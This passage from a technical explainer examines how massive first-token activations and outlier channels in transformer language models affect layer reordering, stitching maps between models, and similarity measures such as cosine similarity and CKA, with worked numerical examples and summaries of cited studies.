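Ng found similar zones in Qwen3.5-27B by comparing the model's states for a fact and a short poem, each in English and Chinese. Over roughly layers 10 to 50, states for the same content in different languages were more alike than states for different content in the same language. Language mattered more near both ends of the model. Ng argues that the layers he could usefully repeat lie in this middle zone. But he used only four texts and subtracted the average of their states before computing the similarities. This makes the four vectors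 sum to zero, which guarantees that some similarities are negative.

### Explanation two: the end layers create and remove the spike

Massive activations are another possible explanation. Every layer between the step-up and step-down blocks receives a first token with the same huge constants, and reordering these middle layers hardly affects those constants. A change near either end can prevent the constants from appearing or alter which layers run without them.

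The experiments above had other aims, so what the spike explanation predicts for each change is an inference from the mechanism.

If we skip the layer that contains the step-up block, the spike never appears and every later layer runs without it. Llama 2 7B can't predict text without its massive activations, so skipping this layer should ruin its predictions even if the layer's only role is to produce the spike. Skipping an earlier layer could have the same result, because the early layers prepare the first token to trigger the spike.

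Repeating the step-up layer by itself should do much less damage. On the second pass, the first token's normalized vector contains little except its spike channels. If its component along the trigger direction is small, the block adds almost nothing. If the component is large, the block adds a second spike. Normalization removes most of the difference between one spike and two from the input to later blocks. The step-down block would therefore write about the same correction as usual, which would cancel only part of the combined spike.

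Repeating a longer block is riskier if the block begins before the step-up layer. On the second pass, the early layers would receive a first token that already carries the spike, which never happened in training. Their attention heads could give that token far too much weight, which would affect every other token.

If we move the step-up layer one place later and the trigger still works, only one more layer runs without the spike. The harm should start small and grow as we move the layer further. Moving a middle layer before the step-up layer should hurt the middle layer's attention heads, because the sink they normally use might not exist yet.

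Under the spike explanation, moving the last layers should do little damage. The step-down block changes only the spike token's own stream. In Llama 3 8B it is the final block, so no later attention block can carry that change to other tokens. Without the cancellation, the model would make a bad prediction at the spike token and the same predictions as before everywhere else. Benchmarks rarely depend on the prediction after the first token of a prompt. In Qwen3-8B, blocks 70 and 72 cancel the spike, so block 71 is the only attention block that could pass the effects of an uncancelled spike to other tokens.

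The scale of ordinary tokens better explains why the last layers can't be moved. Lad and colleagues measured the size of the feed-forward blocks' output in 16 models and found that it grows toward the end of the network. Because a block reads a normalized input, it will probably produce a similarly large output if we move it earlier. The residual stream may have a smaller norm there, so the block would change it too much. This problem affects every token, including those without massive activations.

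One result from *Transformer Layers as Painters* hints that spikes can cause problems in the last layers. When copies of the center layer replaced some of Llama 2 7B's middle layers, the variance of the states rose sharply in the last two layers, but it did not when the model skipped the same layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that repetition pushes the stream out of the format the layers share. The step-down block, in the second-to-last layer, may have received distorted inputs and written huge values to the wrong tokens. Plotting the variance separately for each token would show whether this happened.

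### Do the layer numbers match?

If the spike explanation is right, layers should stop being interchangeable where the spike appears. Checking this requires converting block numbers to layer numbers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who located the step-up and step-down blocks, count blocks from one, with two blocks to a layer, while Westerhoff and colleagues count layers from zero. Block $b$ therefore belongs to layer $\lfloor (b-1)/2 \rfloor$ in the second system, so block 14 of Qwen3-8B is the feed-forward block of layer 6.

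The table identifies the step-up and step-down blocks by layer number, counting from zero. The boundaries for the Llama models come from the similarity groups in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which gives slightly different counts for the early group in the 13B model.

| Model | Step-up layer | Early boundary | Step-down layer | Late boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | After the first 2 layers | 30 | Before the last 2 layers |
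| Llama 2 13B | 3 | After the first 3 or 4 layers | 38 and 39 | Before the last 1 or 2 layers |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | Layer 6 | 34 and 35 | Layer 25 |

In Qwen3-8B, the early boundary is exactly at the step-up layer. This is suggestive, but it could easily be a coincidence in one model. The boundary could have fallen almost anywhere in the first ten layers or so, which makes the chance of a lucky match about one in ten. The late boundary, at layer 25, comes nine layers before the first step-down block. The spike is still at full size there, so its removal can't be the cause of the late boundary.

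Even the early match is inexact. The similarity map has 37 states because it includes the embedding, so state 6 is the stream as it enters layer 6, before the spike, and state 7 is the first state with a spike. A boundary caused by the spike should fall between those two. The map of skipped blocks allows a clearer test, because a block that starts at layer 6 includes the step-up layer but none of the layers before it. If the spike matters most, skipping layer 6 alone should make accuracy collapse.

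The results for both Llama models fit the spike explanation to within about one layer at each end. In the 13B model, the cancellation extends over the last two layers, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues were unsure whether the last group contained one layer or two. They also report that the groups in the 7B model closely match the layers it could do without. But they found the groups using cosine similarity, which a spike can strongly affect. The groups may partly reflect which states contain a spike, and the match would then be weak evidence about why some layers can't move.

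Lad and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only the last token of each text, where spikes are rare, to look for groups of similar layers. They still found distinct groups, so a first-token spike isn't necessary for the layers to form groups.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-410m also fit the spike explanation poorly. When Li clamped their three largest spike channels, the loss of both models more than doubled. If a single layer after the first wrote these spikes, deleting that layer should do similar damage. But in both models, Lad and colleagues found that only deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Perhaps the first layer starts the spike in these models, or several layers write it together, or the clamping did damage beyond removing the spikes.

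Qwen3.5 is one of the families in which Chen and colleagues saw no sudden early jump. Ng still found that the blocks that are useful to repeat in Qwen3.5-27B lie in the middle, with arithmetic scores dropping clearly toward both ends. The usual pattern can apparently occur without an abrupt step-up block. This comparison is loose because it combines a visual judgment about a family with a test of one member.

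The specialized functions of the first and last layers explain more of these results than the spike does. This explanation applies to models with different spike patterns, and it gives a reason why the last layers matter. But the spike probably makes a large difference in Llama 2 7B, so a failed attempt to skip that model's second layer isn't good evidence that the layer uses a different format for ordinary tokens.

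### How to separate the two explanations

A simple experiment would be to skip the step-up layer and add the missing spike by hand. In Qwen3-8B, one would run the full model on many texts and record the average amount that layer 6 adds to the first token's spike channels. One would then skip layer 6, add those averages to the first token, and measure accuracy. If accuracy returns to about what it is after skipping a middle layer, the spike was the main reason layer 6 seemed indispensable. If accuracy stays low, layer 6 must do something important for the other tokens.

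The same idea works for swaps. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so if every text begins with the same start token, that token's state at each layer is always the same. One could store these states from a normal run and give each moved layer the first-token state it received in its original position. Each moved layer would then have its usual attention sink, and any remaining damage would come from the ordinary tokens. This works best in models where only the first token has massive activations, such as Llama 2 13B.

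Neither Sun, Pickett and colleagues nor Lad and colleagues ran this control. The earlier experiment that replaced Llama 2 7B's massive activations with their averages shows that stored constants are good enough substitutes. But all the layers stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could do without the step-up layer if it were given the spike.

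## How do extreme values distort an affine map between two models?

Researchers add a fitted map when they stitch two models together, but not when they move layers within one model. A few extreme values can distort the fit. Most of these maps minimize squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the mapped states and the receiving model's real states, so a value 2,000 times larger than another counts 4 million times as much.

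If every value in a stream with 4,096 channels has size 1, the squared values over a text of 512 tokens add up to about 2.1 million. Raising one channel of the first token to 2,000 adds about 4 million, which is about two thirds of the new total. In a text of 128 tokens, that one squared value would make up 88% of the total.

An exact least-squares fit mostly does not reproduce one extreme value at the expense of all the others.

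### Exact least squares loses about one direction

Let $x_t$ be the sender's state at token $t$ and $y_{tc}$ the receiver's value in channel $c$ at the same token. An affine map has a column of weights $p_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each receiver channel, and its squared error is

$$\sum_c \sum_t \left(x_t \cdot p_c + b_c - y_{tc}\right)^2 .$$

The fit solves a separate problem for each receiver channel, because no term in its objective contains the weights for more than one of them. A spike in receiver channel 12 makes the error in that channel very large but doesn't affect the weights for channel 13.

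A spike in the sender is different, because the weights of every receiver channel read the same sender states. Statisticians measure this kind of influence by leverage. If the rows of $X$ are the sender's states, with a 1 appended to each to account for the constant, the leverage of token $t$ is

$$h_t = x_t\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x_t^\top .$$

A token's leverage ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.5, raising the token's target by 10 raises its fitted value by 5. At 1, the map fits the target exactly. Across 200 texts of 512 tokens each, the average leverage is 0.04. If only one of those 102,400 tokens has a spike of 2,000, its leverage is about 0.98, so the map reproduces its target almost perfectly in every receiver channel.

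But spikes usually come in groups. If all 200 texts start with a spike and the spike tokens have nearly the same vector, the group shares a leverage of about 1 along that vector's direction. The map then passes through the average of their targets, and no single spike token has much effect on it.

To see what this costs the ordinary tokens, suppose that the sender's spike is in channel 7, the receiver's is in channel 12, and the sender's channels are uncorrelated. Let $a_c$ be the weight from channel 7 to receiver channel $c$ that ordinary tokens alone would give. With one spike token for every 511 ordinary ones, the weight becomes approximately

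$$w_c \approx \frac{511\,a_c + 2{,}000\,y_c}{511 + 2{,}000^2},$$

where $y_c$ is the receiver's value in channel $c$ at the first token. In channel 12, $y_c$ is 2,000 and the weight is about 1. In every other channel, $y_c$ is about 1 in size and the weight is nearly 0, whatever $a_c$ was.

Sender channel 7 now affects only receiver channel 12. For ordinary tokens, the map no longer uses the small values in sender channel 7 to predict the receiver's other channels, and it adds an unwanted value of about 1 to receiver channel 12. The weights for the other 4,095 sender channels stay nearly the same.

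Because channels in real streams are correlated, the single lost direction is usually a mixture of channels. With several spike channels, still only one direction is lost if their values keep a fixed ratio, as they do within a model such as Llama 3 8B. Outlier dimensions are even easier to handle because the map includes an added constant.

### Spikes in only one of the models

If only the sender has a spike, the map can set the weights from the spike channel close to zero, which again loses about one direction. Creating a spike that the sender lacks is harder.

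Suppose the sender's first token always has the same ordinary vector $s$, of length 64, while the receiver needs 2,000 in channel 12. With the same simplifying assumptions, the best weights for that channel are

$$p_{12} \approx \frac{2{,}000}{511+64^2}\,s \approx 0.43\,s .$$

The map gives the first token about 1,780, close to its target. But an ordinary token's vector usually has some component along $s$, so the map typically gives it about 28 or −28 in a channel where its value should be about 1. This makes its other channels about 8% too small after normalization. In real models, first tokens are probably easier to tell apart from other tokens than random vectors are from each other, which would make the error smaller.

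Periods create a similar problem for a map from Llama 2 7B to 13B, because 7B spikes at some periods where 13B does not. The map receives nearly parallel vectors at such a period and at the first token, but it has to produce a spike only at the first token. It can do this only by putting large weights on the small differences between the two vectors, and those weights also act on ordinary tokens.

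### Restricted maps and unfinished training lose more

Researchers often restrict a map so that it doesn't fit noise. The restrictions make the weights compete, and spikes then do more damage.

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the sender's channels are uncorrelated, each weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sum_t x_t^2+\lambda}.$$

In the 512-token example, $\sum_t x_t^2$ is 512 for an ordinary channel and about 4 million for the spike channel. Setting $\lambda$ to 1% of the largest sum gives $\lambda \approx 40{,}000$, which shrinks the weights from the spike channel by 1% and those from ordinary channels by about 99%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1% of the average sum is much safer because it shrinks the ordinary weights by only 3%.

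Because a rotation preserves length, it can't turn a spike of 2,000 in the sender into one of 1,000 in the receiver. The receiver's step-down block would then cancel only about half of the spike. Allowing one overall scale factor $g$ creates another problem. For a rotation $Q$, the best factor is

$$g = \frac{\sum_t (x_tQ)\cdot y_t}{\sum_t \lVert x_t\rVert^2}.$$

If the rotation matches the ordinary tokens perfectly, $g$ should be 1. The spike lowers it to 0.67, so the map makes every ordinary vector a third too short and still leaves the spike too large, at about 1,340.

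A low-rank map can use only a limited number of directions, and the fit keeps those that account for the most squared magnitude in the receiver's activations. The first direction it keeps is the spike's, which carries only a constant. This barely matters for a map of rank 1,000, but it uses up a tenth of the capacity of a map of rank 10.

Gradient descent would eventually reach the exact solution, but spikes can make it very slow. The step size has to be small enough to be stable in the steepest direction, which in the example is about 7,800 times as steep as an ordinary one. Even at the largest stable step size, halving the error in an ordinary direction takes about 2,700 steps, whereas one well-chosen step would be enough without the spike.

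Adam's separate step sizes avoid much of this when the spike lies in only a few channels. But Adam also limits how far a parameter can move. Chen and colleagues, who stitched GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models, used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and started the added constants at zero. They budgeted 36,000 steps for a Pythia stitch. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve and averages about half its starting value, so a constant can move by roughly 1.8 at most, which is too little to match an outlier dimension fixed at 8. The weights could still make up the difference if the sender has large constants of its own.

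The training reportedly converged within two passes through the data. But a stitch's total loss can level off while its error in some directions is still large, especially if those directions contribute little to the total.

### A pooled score can prefer the worse map

Spikes can make the fit's score meaningless even when they barely affect the fit itself. An $R^2$ pooled over all tokens and channels weights each value by its squared size, as the loss does.

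In the 512-token example, a map that reproduces the spike and returns zero for everything else has a pooled $R^2$ of 0.66, even though it transfers no information about the text. A map that reproduces every value except the spike, for which it returns zero, has a pooled $R^2$ of only 0.34.

Scoring each channel on ordinary tokens only, then averaging the scores, would rank the two maps correctly. But the average would weight all channels equally, regardless of how much each one affects the receiver, so predictions would still need to be tested separately.

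Chen and colleagues report a case where more missed variance came with a smaller rise in prediction loss, although spikes may not be the reason. They used their stitches to transfer sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild a model's state from a few learned features. After transfer, the rebuilt states missed 39% of the variance in GPT-2 medium and 42% in Gemma 2 9B, but they raised the prediction loss by 0.96 in GPT-2 and 0.85 in Gemma. The two models used different kinds of autoencoder, so the comparison is only suggestive.

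### What masking special tokens leaves in the fit

The maps in that study are exposed to several of these problems. Chen and colleagues fitted them to unnormalized states by minimizing squared error. They took the states from the middle of the network (about three quarters of the way through for Gemma), where a spike written by an early block would still be present. However, they masked all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text.

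If a text begins with a start marker, masking removes the token most likely to spike. Without one, an ordinary word comes first, and in the models tested earlier nearly every word spikes in that position. A mask that covers only special tokens would keep that word, along with periods and line breaks, which spike in some models. Texts were 512 tokens long for GPT-2 and Pythia but only 128 for Gemma, so a surviving first-token spike would make up a larger share of the squared error in Gemma.

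The method also gives up some of the protection of exact least squares. The map from model A to model B trains together with a map from B to A, and a penalty encourages each to undo the other. For a state $h_A$, the penalty includes

$$\lVert T_{B\to A}(T_{A\to B}(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 ,$$

which depends on the weights of all the channels in B at once. A spike in A can therefore influence weights that a separate fit for each channel would have left alone.

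The stitched models still predict text reasonably well. The table gives the loss of each model alone, with a stitch in either direction, and after a round trip through both maps.

| Models (A and B) | A alone | B alone | Stitch from A into B | Stitch from B into A | Round trip starting in A | Round trip starting in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
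| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The strong round-trip results don't show that one model can use the other's state. In the trip from A to B to A, the state never passes through B's layers, so the two maps only have to undo each other, which the penalty trained them to do. The one-way losses are the relevant measure, and they are clearly worse for Pythia and for the step up to the larger Gemma.

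Attributing those gaps to spikes would require checking the first token separately. The close match from GPT-2 small to medium suggests that the map was accurate enough on the first token for that pair, or that its errors there had little effect on the receiver. The gaps may also arise because a smaller sender has less information to pass on.

Masking spike tokens also has a drawback, because the fit no longer constrains the map at those tokens. Suppose the map learns its weights only from ordinary tokens, whose values in channel 7 are about 1. When a spike of 2,000 arrives in that channel, an error of 0.01 in a weight becomes an error of 20 in the output. Even weights that are perfect for ordinary tokens would be wrong for the spike, since they would spread it over whichever receiver channels normally vary with channel 7. A researcher who excludes spike tokens from the fit should therefore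 insert the receiver's own average vector at those positions when running the stitched model.

Chen and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this with chat models. Their stitch between base Gemma models transferred steering vectors that change the language of the answer. A German vector moved from the 2B model to the 9B model produced German answers 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. When they stitched the instruction-tuned versions of the two models, vectors for formatting instructions transferred much less well, especially from the small model to the large one.

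Their tentative explanation is that they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, which includes template tokens marking where each turn starts and ends. They had trained the stitch on ordinary web text, which contained no such tokens. This is plausible, but they also point out that some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so the vectors themselves were probably noisy.

### A cosine of 0.97 and no usable state

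Rescaling every state to length 1 before fitting a map can stop spike tokens, whose vectors are very long, from dominating the fit. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) did this for the receiver's states when training a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The map fitted well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and an $R^2$ of 0.88 in the rescaled space.

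They then ran the receiver on 396 questions that required combining several facts from a short context, and replaced its layer 16 states with states translated from the sender's layer 8. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What the receiver uses at layer 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own states | 8.8% |
| Its own states plus 1% of the translated ones | 9.3% |
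| A blend with 30% of the translated states | 4.9% |
| Translated states, rescaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated states, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Translated states from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

The unscaled translation failed because its vectors were too short. Their average length was 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own. Later blocks would at first process them normally, because normalization removes a uniform scale, but those blocks would then add much larger vectors to the stream. Replacing the states with zeros did exactly as badly.

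Rescaling raised the score only from one correct answer to three. Zhang and Xin infer that the difference in length contributes little and that an error in direction is the more important limit. They seem right about direction, but the small gain doesn't show that length contributes little. If either fault alone is enough to ruin the answers, fixing one will barely help, however serious it was.

The result for the wrong questions hardly supports their further interpretation that the translated states carry information about a particular question. States from the right question scored 0.8% after rescaling and 0.3% before, and states from the wrong question scored 0.6%, which are differences of one or two answers.

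This failure can occur even at a cosine of 0.97 if much of each vector is constant. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels of magnitude 0.2 and ten outlier dimensions that stay at 8. The ten constants make up about 80% of each vector's squared length, so a map that returned only those constants for every input would have a cosine of about 0.89. The part that depends on the text is only 45% as long as the full vector, and a cosine of 0.97 allows an error about half as long as that part.

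This example may exaggerate the problem in Pythia. If the reported $R^2$ of 0.88 was computed with each channel's average subtracted, the constants didn't produce it, and the map captured much of the variation between tokens.

The first token is another possible cause. Clamping Pythia-410m's spike channels makes it predict text very badly, so a faulty first token could have hurt every answer. Scaling each vector to the length of the receiver's vector at the same token would restore the spike's size, but scaling all of them to one average length would not. A control could keep the receiver's own state at the first token and replace only the states at later tokens. If the answers recovered, the states at those tokens would be more compatible than the result implies.

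Zhang and Xin acknowledge that the experiment is narrow in scope. It covers one pair of models, one layer and one task, and the receiver was already poor at the task. When the sender instead passed on what it had gathered as text, the receiver got 8.3% right, so there was little useful information to gain.

### One mean and one deviation for a whole layer

A gentler rescaling standardizes each layer as a whole. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compute one mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each layer, pooled over examples, token positions and channels. They replace every value $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ before fitting the map. This keeps layers with large values from dominating a map that covers all layers at once.

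Applying the same formula to every channel preserves their relative scale, so a channel 40 times larger than another stays 40 times larger. Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation would remove that difference. An exact affine fit would give the same predictions either way, because its weights can compensate for the rescaling. The choice matters for ridge regression, low-rank maps and gradient training, the method Sudakov and colleagues use.

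The map is fit only to the last token of each prompt, which avoids nearly all first-token spikes. The spikes could still affect the fit through the pooled statistics if these include first tokens. In the 512-token example, one spike raises $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.7. Errors on ordinary values in that layer would then count about a third as much as in a layer without spikes, so training would favor the layers before the step-up block and after the step-down block.

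Outlier dimensions remain at the last token too. The method uses one feature map for all layers, but the constants differ between layers, so the map has to infer the right constants from its input. The map includes a small nonlinear network, which may make this easier.

For each receiver layer, the other part of the map mixes the states of all the sender's layers, using weights that depend on the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested how often a mapped state was closer to the receiver's real state for the same prompt than to its state for any other prompt. For maps from a smaller model to a larger one, this happened 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that paired each layer with one at the same relative depth.

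This test is less vulnerable to constants than a pooled $R^2$. If a channel has the same value for every prompt, an error in that channel moves the mapped state away from all the candidates equally, so the closest candidate stays the same. Channels with large variance still influence the result more than others.

The learned weights usually rose with depth but spread over a band of neighboring sender layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers in different models correspond many to many. Performance fell when they cut each band down to its strongest layer, but that map had learned to use the whole band. The version trained with one layer per match is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse, though part of its disadvantage may come from using the same pairing for every prompt.

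One would also expect residual streams to produce a band of layers, because neighboring layers hold similar states and a map can mix them in many ways with nearly the same result. The band therefore doesn't show that several sender layers together compute what one receiver layer computes.

Maps to or from Gemma were consistently less accurate. This might be partly because Gemma's extreme values grow more smoothly with depth than Llama's, but Gemma also differs from the other two families in many other ways.

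### Training on the task can make unlike layers look compatible

All the maps so far are fitted to reproduce the receiver's states. A researcher can instead train the stitch on the final task, such as predicting the next token. Spikes then affect the loss only through their effect on the predictions, however large they are. Chen and colleagues avoided this because it requires gradients through the later layers of both models. Zhang and Xin suggest that future work should optimize for what the receiver can use, which points toward this kind of training.

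That is sensible for building a hybrid model that works, but it makes the stitch a worse measure of compatibility. Hernandez and colleagues had noticed that late layers of an image network could feed much earlier ones with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2025) investigated why in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten image classifiers of each of two designs, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, from different starting weights. For every layer, they checked which layer each method rated as most similar, which should be the layer itself within a single network and the layer in the same position between two networks.

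| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch that matches states, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Stitch that matches states, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

The task-trained stitches started from the state-matching solution, which passes the test within a network, so the further training on the task caused the failures there. Balogh and Jelasity then built detectors to distinguish a layer's normal states from unusual ones. In one ResNet, feeding the output of the last of eight blocks into the position after the first gave the same accuracy as the intact network, even though the detector could perfectly separate the stitched states from the normal ones.

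Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that stitching can succeed even when the sender and receiver respond to different information. Their receiver recognized handwritten digits by shape, while their sender had seen only plain patches of color, with one color for each digit class. After training on the color patches, the stitched model scored 100%, although none of its inputs contained a digit. Replacing the sender with random noise arranged in ten clusters also worked. With ten classes, the stitch only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiver labels correctly. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), such results occur because standard stitching ignores which changes to the input leave each model's representation unchanged.

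Next-token prediction is harder to satisfy this way, because the stitch has to preserve enough information to choose among tens of thousands of tokens in varied contexts. These experiments therefore don't prove that a task-trained stitch between language models would be equally misleading. But an affine map between two streams of 4,096 channels has almost 17 million weights, so training could easily find a map whose outputs the receiver would never produce by itself.

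Tedeschini's University of Bologna master's thesis, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, hints at this. It stitches together Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, and some of the hybrids work. However, in a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the stitched states form a separate cluster from the receiver's own states for the same tokens. A few extreme channels could produce this gap by themselves, since such a plot mainly shows the largest differences. Repeating the plot without those channels would show whether the remaining channels also differ.

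## How do extreme values distort measures of similarity?

Tedeschini's plot mainly shows the largest differences between states, and numerical similarity scores have the same weakness. One channel or one token can determine a score without anyone noticing, because there is no check like the one in stitching, where a faulty stitch makes the stitched model predict badly.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ channels,

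$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so each channel contributes one term to the sum. The formula pairs channel 1 with channel 1, which makes sense only within one model or between close relatives whose channels keep their numbers.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this sum to find out which channels make tokens look alike. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 channels, and averaged every channel's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. If all channels contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average similarity.

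In layer 11 of XLNet, two random tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and a single channel supplies 99.6% of it. Different tokens look almost identical by this measure because one channel has much larger values than the rest. In the final layer, the leading channel has an average value of 180, while the other channels average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Similarity scores can still be useful when their average is high. If the extreme channel had the same value for every token, it would raise all the similarities by roughly the same amount, and the other channels would still determine which pairs are most alike. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the leading channels, recalculated every similarity, and correlated the new scores with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original scores that the remaining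 channels explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest channel | $r^2$ without that channel | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

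In BERT's layer 11, the other 767 channels explain less than 5% of the differences in similarity. GPT-2's final layer works differently. Its largest channel supplies most of the average but has little effect on which pairs score higher, and the differences depend mostly on the next two channels. (The paper also gives figures for five removed channels. They equal the figures for three to the last digit in every layer of all four models, which is probably a copying error.)

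Extreme values can distort Euclidean distance even more than cosine similarity. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed with and without three channels have an $r^2$ of 0.002, compared with 0.490 for cosines. This is likely due to spikes at the first token. The texts were 128 tokens long, so about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. A spike can put such a pair thousands of units apart, whereas cosines are always between −1 and 1.

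### Do the dominant channels matter to the model?

The channels that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions, so the score can misrepresent what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel set one channel at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant channels made almost no difference. The mismatch between a channel's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was weaker in BERT.

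This result need not contradict Li's experiment, in which clamping GPT-2's three spike channels more than doubled the loss, because the methods differed. Li clamped the channels between every pair of layers, including the middle ones, where attention heads use the spike. Timkey and van Schijndel also set a channel's normalization scale and shift to zero. In GPT-2, this hides the channel from the block that reads it, but the channel still counts toward the length by which normalization divides all the others. Their result is therefore good evidence that the late layers take little information from these channels, but weaker evidence that the model could do without them.

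Delisle and Tan (2026) separate those two claims in a study of the middle layers, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified the first principal component, or leading direction, along which a layer's states vary most. They replaced each token's position along it with the average over all tokens, which removes the variation in that direction. In a second test, they used the average over tokens at the same place in the text. The table gives the prediction loss.

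| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the same place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

The first three models need the direction, but only its average value at each token position. A similarity score dominated by this direction would measure token position and almost nothing about the text. In Pythia and Qwen, the average for each position isn't enough, so the direction must also carry something that varies between texts, possibly which of the later tokens have spikes.

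### Standardizing the channels

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each channel's mean $\mu_i$ over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Every channel then has the same variance, so none can dominate. To test this, they compared the models' similarity scores for 4,577 word pairs with people's ratings. Each word's vector was the average of its states across 200 to 500 sentences.

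Standardization brought the models closer to the human ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Before standardization, the last layers seemed to lose information about word meaning, which is a common conclusion. Afterward, they did about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme channels vary too much between tokens.

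The average cosines of the four models originally differed widely by model and layer. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five extreme channels from each layer, the average never exceeded 0.25, and the models followed similar curves. Much of the apparent difference between the models' geometries therefore came from a few channels, though two models can have the same average cosine and still represent words very differently.

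### Short texts look more alike than long ones

Researchers often compare whole texts by averaging the states of all their tokens, which is called mean pooling. A spike's influence then depends on the length of the text.

Suppose that the first token of every text has a spike of 2,000, and that averaging the ordinary content leaves a vector of length 32, whatever the text's length. In a text of 20 tokens, the spike contributes 2,000/20 = 100 to the average. In a text of 200 tokens, it contributes only 10. If two texts have unrelated content, their cosine depends only on the spike:

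$$\frac{100\cdot 100}{100^2+32^2} \approx 0.91 \;\text{ for two short texts}, \qquad \frac{10\cdot 10}{10^2+32^2} \approx 0.09 \;\text{ for two long ones}.$$

A short text and a long text have a similarity score of 0.28. Two models might therefore appear to group texts the same way only because both group them by length. Leaving the first token out of the average fixes this if no other token has a spike.

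### One value in ten million

Cosine similarity can't compare separately trained models, because their channels don't correspond. Linear CKA avoids this problem. Put the states of one model in a table $X$, with one row per token and one column per channel, and those of the other in $Y$, with the same tokens in the same order. Subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

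where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ shows how strongly a channel of one model varies with a channel of the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Take two tables of random numbers with 10,000 tokens, 1,000 channels and a variance of 1, so that nothing in one relates to anything in the other. $Y^\top X$ has a million entries. Each is a sum of 10,000 random products and has an average square of 10,000, so the numerator is about $10^{10}$. $X^\top X$ has similar entries, plus 1,000 on the diagonal that are each about 10,000. The squares of the diagonal entries add $10^{11}$. This gives

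$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{10^{10}}{10^{11}+10^{10}} \approx 0.09.$$

Unrelated random tables of $n$ tokens and $p$ channels would have a CKA of $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.86 for 128 tokens and 768 channels. A high CKA from a short sample can therefore be weak evidence of similarity. Real channels are correlated, which reduces the effective number of channels and lowers this baseline.

If one value in each table is then changed to 2,000 at the same token, one entry of $Y^\top X$ becomes about 4 million, and its square is $1.6\times10^{13}$. The same term appears in the denominator. Everything else in the calculation is more than 100 times smaller, so the score rises to 0.99.

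The table shows what happens in other cases.

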